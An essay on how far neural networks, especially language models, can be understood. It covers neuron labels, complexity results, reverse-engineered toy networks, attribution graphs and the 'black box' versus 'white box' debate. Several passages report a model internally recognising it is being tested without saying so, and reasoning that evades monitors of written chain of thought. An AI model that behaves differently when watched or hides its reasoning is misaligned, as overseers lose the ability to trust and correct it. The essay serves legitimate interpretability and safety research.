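Plausible labels are weak evidence that someone has understood a neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis seemed to show a dead salmon's brain responding to photographs of people.

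A better test of a neuron's label is whether it helps predict when the neuron fires. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The judge could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, though they also found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic. testingthewaters wants the same tests run on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on the inputs where an explanation would be most useful.

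Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, there may be too many for a person to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied for each input, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models using the same limit on the rise in loss. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has so many more neurons. At one minute per neuron, without a break, a person would need more than six months to examine those the larger model needs for a single token.

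The 2026 findings therefore weaken the case that superposition makes networks opaque, but the number of neurons is still a problem. The findings also don't show that understanding each neuron separately would be enough to understand what hundreds of thousands of them do together.

### Which properties cause opacity?

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, by the philosopher Søgaard (2023), lists five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity: size, continuity, nonlinearity, instrumentality and incrementality. Søgaard asks which of them are sufficient for opacity, since people who want to make networks more transparent could otherwise work on removing a property that isn't causing the problem. For example, some researchers convert a network's continuous numbers to binary ones, but this won't make the network transparent if continuity isn't a source of opacity.

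A property is not sufficient for opacity if even one model that has it is readable. Continuity is not sufficient, because a linear formula with fractional weights is continuous and may have only three terms. Nonlinearity is not sufficient either, because the CORELS list is nonlinear but readable. Instrumentality can be taken to mean that training selects weights only as a means to accurate predictions, and incrementality that it builds them up in small steps. On those readings, neither is sufficient, because a programmer can fit a three-term formula by making many small adjustments that reduce its errors, and the result is as readable as any other three-term formula.

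Of a network's size, its nonlinearity and its parts' lack of assigned meanings, size comes closest to explaining by itself why the network is hard to understand. But size makes a model opaque only when nobody can find a short description that covers its behaviour. A table with a billion entries is easy to understand if each entry is the product of its row and column numbers, because that one rule describes them all. Nonlinearity rules out the simplest such description for a network, a single list of weights for the inputs. Because the network's parts have no assigned meanings, researchers also have no hint of where to look for another.

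### Why training is hard to follow

Søgaard distinguishes the opacity of a finished network from what he calls training-opacity, which means that experts cannot tell by inspection how the training data led to the weights. Stein and Raidl study the broader problem of not understanding how the weights change during training. They compare training with complex systems in nature and find three shared properties: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to outside conditions (for a network, its training data).

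Most networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the program calculates the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

A model with two weights can show the feedback. Its output is w1 × w2 × x, and its only training example is the input 1 with the correct output 1. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, each update adds 0.2 × (1 − w1w2) × w2 to w1, and 0.2 × (1 − w1w2) × w1 to w2. If w1 starts at 2 and w2 at 0.1, the first update raises w1 by 0.016 and w2 by 0.32. The change in w2 is 20 times as large because w1 started 20 times as large as w2. In a real network, each weight's update can depend on all the other weights, and every update changes the weights used to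 calculate the next.

The same model can be very sensitive to its starting weights. Both weights rise towards 1 if they start at 0.01, fall towards −1 if they start at −0.01, and never move if they start at exactly 0.

For large networks, Stein and Raidl cite coarser evidence, which concerns the probability distribution from which researchers draw the starting weights. In one experiment, changing a single parameter of that distribution determined whether training converged at all. In another, the choice between two similar distributions changed the test error by up to 12 per cent. Stein and Raidl consider these changes to the distribution small, but concede that others may disagree. A new distribution can alter every starting weight, so the experiments don't show what happens after a tiny change to a few of them.

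Sensitivity to starting conditions makes weather hard to predict because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly. Researchers who train a network, however, know its starting weights exactly and can repeat the run, apart from differences caused by rounding and hardware. According to Stein and Raidl, the difficulty with networks is that researchers usually can't anticipate, even roughly, how a way of choosing the starting weights will affect learning, so they often have to guess and try again. They suggest that feedback may be one reason why nobody has a workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks change. Researchers rely on experiments instead, with the risks of biased design and results that others can't reproduce.

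A network's predictions can depend on small details of its training data. Stein and Raidl cite a 2017 study by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, too slight for a person to see, changed the trained network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples matters too. In a 2009 experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognize rectangles, ellipses and triangles, starting with regular versions such as squares and circles. How well it did on new images depended on when they switched to the more varied shapes.

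Stein and Raidl argue from these three properties that some opacity may be irreducible. They are right that the properties are essential to how networks learn, since gradient descent without feedback between the weights would no longer be gradient descent. But the two-weight model has feedback and sensitivity to its starting point, and it is still easy to understand. When the steps are small, w1² − w2² stays almost constant during training, so a short calculation from the starting weights roughly predicts their final values. A process with both properties can therefore become understandable once somebody finds the right quantity to track.

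No one has found such a rule for everything that happens in a large network. Perhaps none exists, but Stein and Raidl would need a further argument to show that. They note that biologists can describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall without following each animal, and they recommend looking for similar broad descriptions of training. Their phrase "may be irreducible" fairly states what they have shown, but they go too far when they add that reducing opacity might be a pipe dream unless developers build interpretable models from the outset.

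### How hard are questions about a model?

Computer scientists can measure one part of the difficulty exactly, by working out how much computation it takes to answer a precise question about a model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) does this for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

Suppose a bank gives an applicant 3 points for a job, 2 for savings, 2 for a clean credit record and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 5. This is a linear model with a threshold, or perceptron. An applicant with savings and a clean record, but no job and no home, has 4 points, so the bank refuses her. Barceló and colleagues define four questions that she might ask:

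- **Minimum change required:** Would changing at most k facts alter the decision? For her the answer is yes even with k = 1, because owning a home would give her a fifth point.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** Is there a set of at most k facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are? With k = 2 there is. Without a job or a home, nobody can score more than 4. No single fact is enough.
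- **Check sufficient reason:** Does a particular set of facts guarantee the decision?
- **Count completions:** If some facts are fixed and the rest left open, how many combinations would the bank approve? Among the eight combinations without a job, it would approve only one.

Complexity classes describe how the work grows as models get larger. A problem is in PTIME if some procedure always solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes", and coNP those for which it can quickly check evidence for a "no". Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could get instant answers to NP questions. #P concerns counting a problem's solutions. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in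 it. Most computer scientists believe that no PTIME procedure solves an NP-complete problem, but nobody has proved it.

Barceló and colleagues obtained these results:

| Question | Linear models | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | PTIME | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
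| Count completions | #P-complete | PTIME | #P-complete |

The first question is easy for a linear model because each fact contributes a fixed number of points. A program can rank the possible changes by their effect and try the largest first. In a network, the effect of one change depends on the other inputs, so no such ranking is reliable. ReLU units can also reproduce the basic operations of logic. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) is "not x", and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is "x1 and x2". Networks can therefore represent any logical circuit, and any hard puzzle that such a circuit can express.

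The table supports the common view that networks are harder to explain than the other two kinds of model, except that counting is #P-complete for both networks and linear models. It does not rank linear models against trees. The answers along an applicant's path through a tree always form a sufficient reason, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete.

According to another result, the minimum-change question is also harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that an unproved assumption about complexity classes holds and the weights have a limited number of digits.

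Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about a network's internal parts in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a circuit as a subset of the neurons, and call it sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when the other neurons are removed. Finding a sufficient circuit with at most a given number of neurons is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to work for all possible inputs. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can achieve any of the five kinds of approximation they considered for finding the smallest sufficient circuit.

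The gap between one input and all inputs helps explain why a circuit can match a network on every test but fail on new inputs, much as the two small networks did.

A program can answer some weaker questions quickly. Given two sets of inputs, it can find the neurons that respond strongly to everything in the first set and to nothing in the second. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output for one input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change that output. One way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think popular circuit-finding methods succeed mainly at this easier task, which would explain why different methods often find different circuits.

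All these hardness results describe the worst case across a class of models, and a particular model may be much easier to analyze. If the loan network's 20 inputs were all yes-or-no facts, there would be only 2^20 possible applicants, just over a million. A laptop could run the network on all of them in less than a minute and find the smallest change that would help any one of them. With 60 such facts, there would be about 10^18 possible applicants, too many to check this way. Trained networks might have a structure that allows a faster method. Adolfi and colleagues thought the evidence in 2025 was against this, and the later findings about neurons do not settle it, because the researchers did not test these particular questions.

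Programs called SAT solvers often solve large NP-complete problems in practice, and a researcher could translate the single-input circuit question into a form these solvers accept. Counting completions exactly is #P-complete for linear models, but Barceló and colleagues show that a program can approximate the count as closely as anyone wants in reasonable time. They also show that, under standard assumptions, no program can do this for networks.

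People may be unable to use an explanation even if it is easy to compute. A computer could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model's decision, but if the model has a million inputs, that reason might be a list of 400,000 facts. Barceló and colleagues therefore don't offer their measure as a definition of what people find understandable.

Computer chips show that people can understand a system even when general questions about systems of its kind are computationally hard. Deciding whether an arbitrary logical circuit can ever output 1 is NP-complete, yet engineers understand the chips they design. They build each chip from adders, memories and other parts whose purposes they know, so they seldom have to solve the general problem. Researchers who study a trained network must first find out whether it has any such parts.

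## How much of a fully accessible model can researchers explain?

Researchers have found parts with recognizable purposes in a few small networks. In their field, mechanistic interpretability, they use a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. Their results are hard to compare because explanations can be useful in different ways, such as helping people predict what the network will do with new inputs, change its behaviour as they intend, or prove a limit on its errors.

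A single description is enough to do all of this for network B, one of the two small networks from earlier. B returns the size of the difference between its inputs, so its output at (0.3, 0.8) must be 0.5. Reversing the sign of the second unit's outgoing weight should make it return x1 − x2, and the algebra confirms this. The original network's output can't exceed 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1, because two such numbers can't differ by more than 1.

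An explanation of a larger network may pass one of these tests and fail the others. An imitation may predict a network's outputs while working quite differently inside, as Wiener noted of circuits. An engineer may find that raising an activation makes a chatbot more polite, without knowing what else the activation affects. A proof covers untested inputs, but only for a precisely defined property.

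### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models. It stores a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each possible input. Components called attention heads combine the two inputs, 512 ReLU neurons process the result, and an output matrix gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. The network has about 226,000 weights, nearly 19 times as many as the loan network.

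Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

By then the network was adding by rotation. Picture each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Turning through the angle for 100 and then the angle for 50 leads to the angle for 150. That is also the point for 37, because complete turns make no difference. The embeddings contain the cosine and sine of each angle. Writing w for 2πk/113, the attention heads and neurons combine them according to a standard identity, and do the same for the sine:

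cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The output matrix then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the correct one. At frequency 14, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

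The evidence for this came from the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embeddings, only six frequencies were appreciable in size, and later parts of the network used five of them. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, reproduced the output matrix with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. The researchers then measured what the neurons contributed to each wave. For the cosine at frequency 14, the main terms were 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), which is very nearly a multiple of the identity above.

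The researchers tested the explanation by altering the network. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each based on one frequency, did not change accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, whereas removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the output matrix uses, the network did worse than random guessing.

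The explanation also made the training easier to follow. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies, and then with those frequencies removed. They found that the rotation method had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy on those pairs jumped afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. But the researchers could identify which frequencies to track only from the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

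Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that the layer of ReLU neurons was still a black box. The earlier work had established the layer's inputs and outputs, but had not explained how neurons that only add their inputs and set negative sums to zero could produce products of cosines.

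Yip and colleagues answered that question for a related network that adds modulo 59. This network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies at half the total angle, so the neurons have to double that angle. Each neuron applies ReLU to a wave with its own shift, and its outgoing weights follow a wave with twice that shift. Summing over the neurons resembles estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, and the exact area is two thirds of the cosine score the network needs. The method works poorly when the two points are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle, so the network uses additional frequencies to compensate.

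*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that neural networks trained with different settings can learn different methods for the same sum.

Researchers may also miss a simple method because they are analysing it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Powers of the same number can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A transform based on these exponents showed that the embeddings needed only a few frequencies, as they do for addition, and that the network was turning multiplication into addition.

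### Tracing one answer in a language model

Nobody has a comparable account of large language models. Anthropic's interpretability team writes on its publications page that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In 2025 the team published attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches one answer to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

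The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers using features, which are easier to label than the neurons seemed to be at the time. For a given prompt, they replace the neurons with the features and correct for any resulting error. They also hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others. Each feature's direct effect on later features is then linear, so a program can calculate it. The program draws a graph with features as points and their effects as arrows, then removes the weak ones. Finally, the researchers alter features in the original model to check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

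In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

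Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The figure of a quarter is the researchers' own judgement of prompts they chose, so it doesn't measure the share of the model they understood. The method also holds attention fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the word "Dallas".

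### Networks built with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar loss.

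One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its kind. This is about as clear as an account of a network gets. But the models were small, and Gao and colleagues estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Companies are unlikely to use that much computation for a product, so the method mostly helps explain models that aren't used in products.

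### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Labels and successful interventions don't show how much an explanation has left out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring understanding by how short a proof of the model's performance it makes possible. Running a small model on every input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes a lot of computation. Someone who knows how the model works should be able to skip most of that computation.

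Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models do this by attending most to the largest number and copying it. The attention a number gets grows about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by 1.

One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. For the input 12, 30, 60, 59, researchers can guarantee a correct answer by checking only simpler inputs that contain 60, end in 59 and use at most one other number from the list, such as 12, 12, 60, 59. If neither 12 nor 30 can change the answer on its own, a mixture of them can't either. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention grows with the size of the number.

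| Proof | Operations, roughly | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Numbers it leaves unexplained, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention grows | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs rely on simplifications that are only approximately true. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better when the simplification was closer to what the model did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations in general, since explanations do better on it when they are accurate and simple.

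The main obstacle is noise. A proof has to cover the worst case for anything it doesn't explain. If 100 unexplained parts each shift a score by 0.01 in random directions, the total shift will typically be about 0.1. But unless the proof rules out all the shifts going in the same direction, it must allow for a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances can grow until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel out.

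Later researchers have extended the method. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks trained on algebraic operations, and its own explanation gave better guarantees with shorter proofs. Yip and colleagues proved a bound for their layer of ReLU neurons without running the layer on every input.

People had to write all these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The simplest version treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, but in a small story-writing model that feature supplied on average 30 per cent of a neuron's total feature input. The method can give a meaningful bound for a single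 layer of neurons, but not yet for a whole model.

Even if the proofs became practical, they would need a complete specification of what the model should do. "Pick the largest number" is a complete specification, but nobody has one for giving good medical advice.

### Ten weights, 32 weights, 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, has a stricter standard for understanding. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC wants to derive an estimate of each network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on sample inputs.

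To decide whether such an estimate amounts to full understanding, ARC counts the coincidences it depends on. A fact that had an even chance of being true counts as one bit. For a ten-weight network that compares two numbers, ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four, which added up to 14 bits. Four comparisons between coefficients added another 4 bits, and two pairs of coefficients that had to match to within one part in 2,048 added 11 bits each. The total was 40 bits. Training plausibly needed at least that many to select those weights, so ARC considers the network fully understood. The analysis predicted about one error in 13,000, close to the measured rate.

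ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432. The larger network picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do, such as two that track the largest number so far. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own.

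The addition network has more than 500 times as many weights as the one ARC could not explain. It was easier to explain partly because modular addition has a neat mathematical structure for the network to use. The standards also differ. Nanda and colleagues could replace neurons with formulas and run the network to see whether it still worked, whereas ARC requires the explanation to predict how often the network will fail. Hilton (2026) argues in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* for an intermediate target, which is to deduce an estimate at least as accurate as one from random samples, using the same amount of computation. For most of the larger *AlgZoo* networks, ARC would regard even that as a major breakthrough.

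### Whether to keep trying

Some leading researchers no longer make full understanding their main aim. Nanda, whose addition network had encouraged that aim, now leads a team at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure whether a method helped with AI safety. In a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

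Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted from trying to fully understand networks towards safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and other work was more urgent. Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also needed to find out why its models had misbehaved in real incidents.

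ARC defends the older ambition, arguing that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models. Language models can easily do the *AlgZoo* tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to explain a network with a few hundred weights. However, ARC's version of the ambition might not make networks understandable to people. ARC wants an algorithm that produces the estimates, and a person could rely on the resulting error rate without being able to follow the reasoning.

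Cammarata, who argues against superposition, is more hopeful that people can understand models. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools as well as newer models for the much higher estimate in 2026. The retrained image model is the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood to Cammarata. That is a reason to keep trying, but feeling that a network is mostly understood is a weaker standard than ARC's.

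The critics have the better case about where to put effort now, since models are already in use and full explanations exist only for tiny ones. But they haven't shown that full understanding is impossible. The multiplication networks looked messy until somebody tried another transform, and something similar could happen with larger models.

Lindsey reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. One learns to turn activations into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases in which the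 model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. They checked these findings with independent methods.

The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a false detail could survive if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. The descriptions did become more informative as training went on. Other tools read out individual concepts instead of writing sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one of these mainly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on translation tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

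Partial tools like these make a model less of a black box in the sense of a system too complex for anyone to understand, but only for the particular questions they help answer. An investigator might learn that Claude suspected it was being tested and still be unable to follow how it composed its reply. The tools don't help when a model's workings are kept secret, because they need access to its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions for popular open models, so outsiders can study those models, but a customer who can only send prompts to Claude cannot use the same method on it.

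## Are language models black boxes or white boxes?

Researchers cannot explain most of what a large language model does, yet developers routinely change what it does by training it further. In September 2023 Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that this ability makes neural networks white boxes, whereas human brains are black boxes. She opposed a moratorium on AI research and wanted to show that developers could control advanced AI. Later that year she and Quintin Pope expanded the argument in the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at about 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

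### Changing a network without understanding it

Belrose's comparison begins with how people raise children. Parents can't see which of a child's neurons are firing, let alone adjust the connections between them. Brain scanners measure activity only coarsely, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Adults therefore rely on role models, rewards and punishments. Belrose finds these methods strikingly effective, since most people absorb the values of their culture. But a child may do the exact opposite of what a parent intended.

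A developer can read and alter every weight in a network. Backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates the slopes gradient descent needs, is efficient because it uses the network's internal structure. The bank's loan network has 12,301 adjustable numbers, counting its constants. Someone who could alter them but see only the final score would have to run the network once, then nudge each number in turn and run it again, which takes 12,302 runs to find the slopes for one applicant. Backpropagation finds them all with roughly the work of three runs. For a model with 7 billion weights, nudging would take about 7 billion runs, while backpropagation would still take the work of about three. The developer doesn't need to know what any of the weights is for in either case.

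Belrose infers that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick", because its calculation includes everything the network computes. Suppose some of a network's weights encoded a secret plan to kill its users. The plan would not improve the ratings people give the network, and gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, so training would tend to repurpose those weights.

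Pope and Belrose add that developers control everything a model receives as input. They can reset its memory and repeat an experiment exactly, which psychologists can't do with people. Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, up to very high levels of capability.

### Weights, knobs and a broken thermostat

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, replied that having a network's weights is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. He saw access to the weights as a reason for hope, though the slow pace of interpretability research made him doubtful. He also expected that researchers who began to understand networks would notice wasted or duplicated work in them, and could use this to build much more capable AI before they knew how to make it safe. To avoid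 that, they would have to stop improving capabilities just when improving them had become easier and cheaper.

Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood the white-box argument. Pope's point was that people can control a system better with an optimizer that uses the system's internals than with one that doesn't, even if they have no idea how the system works. He said this had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

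Belrose's wording had made the misunderstanding likely. She had written that people can "analyze and manipulate computer programs however we want at essentially no cost". A commenter objected that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and that interpretability researchers spend months on a single project. The commenter compared Belrose's claim to a pedestrian passing a dumpster that contains a suitcase full of money. He could take the suitcase with almost no effort, but he doesn't know it's there.

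In reply, Belrose defended the part of her claim about manipulation. Gradient descent costs very little compared with brain surgery, and she thought it would be enough to make AI behave well. She regarded interpretability, her own field, as a useful extra. If she worried that retraining had left the original model intact underneath, she could have the retrained model write text and then train a new network on that text, though this would take a lot of computing power.

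The commenter was right that being easy to change and being easy to understand are separate properties. A sealed box with many knobs on the outside is easy to adjust but still a black box. A thermostat with a broken dial can switch at only one temperature, but anyone can quickly learn how its strip of two metals bends as it warms.

The two sides hardly differ on how well people can understand language models. Belrose has also written that no complete description of a language model will be intuitive to people, because it would be too complex to hold in mind. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* accepts her point about training but defends the label "black box", arguing that models are black boxes relative to people, though not to gradient descent. This fits Humphreys's definition, which treats opacity as relative to a particular person. Belrose's "white box" describes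 what a developer with white-box access can do. The same network is a black box in both senses of the term to a customer of a closed model, who can't read or retrain it.

### Two statements in place of two labels

Byrnes was sick of arguing about the terms and asked everyone to stop using them. He offered two statements that he hoped both sides could accept:

- If a language model reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt, it might take decades of work to give a satisfying, intuitive answer to the question of why it didn't answer "banana".
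- Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights. Nobody can do this with a brain, even a mouse's.

The first statement sets language models apart from most engineered things. If an airplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly. Programmers who work on the Linux kernel can often explain its odd behaviour within minutes. Byrnes did not think either statement alone was enough to make someone optimistic or pessimistic about AI risk.

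In a comment on Byrnes's post, Kaj Sotala doubted the first statement. He expected researchers to have a fairly rigorous way of answering such questions in less than a decade, unless developers switched to designs that work on entirely different principles. Another commenter suggested looking for the training examples that pushed the model towards "apple", instead of tracing its internal workings. The attribution graphs described earlier, which appeared less than two years after Byrnes's post, give Sotala some support. But they worked for only a minority of prompts, so Byrnes may still be right about the others.

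### The problem that recent advances had "resolved"

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the black-box problem no longer existed, both in a 2023 letter to President Joe Biden and in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to an inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. In the evidence, the firm praised open-source AI and warned against overbearing regulation. It wrote that supporters of safety guidelines often refer to the "black box" nature of AI models, whose logic is not transparent, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", ensuring the integrity of open-source models.

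*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the sentence and describes what followed. The firm had not said which advances it meant. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on this problem, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false.

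Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, but acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true. In his statement for the forum, *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (6 December 2023), he complained that people who predict catastrophe often provide "minimal or no data" for their claims.

The firm had recruited more than a dozen people to sign the statement, including Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the economist Tyler Cowen. Another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, said that he hadn't proofread it and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected the record with either government. Yudkowsky and Soares are parties to the wider dispute about AI risk, but Casado and Carmack agree with them that the sentence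 was wrong.

Even if Belrose is right, the firm's sentence to the Lords was wrong, because it was about the logic behind a model's conclusions, which nobody can read off the weights. The firm could truthfully have said that anyone can read and retrain an open-weight model. In a 2025 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

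### Does training reach what nobody can see?

Apart from the labels, the two sides disagree about whether developers can reliably shape the behaviour of a network they don't understand, including in situations they never tested.

People control some processes without understanding them in detail. One commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* gave the example of rocket exhaust. Engineers can't steer it once it is burning, but they can design the rocket so that the exhaust behaves as they want. The commenter argued that developers can similarly change a model quite predictably during training. For example, the models that are good at chess are the ones with a lot of chess in their training data.

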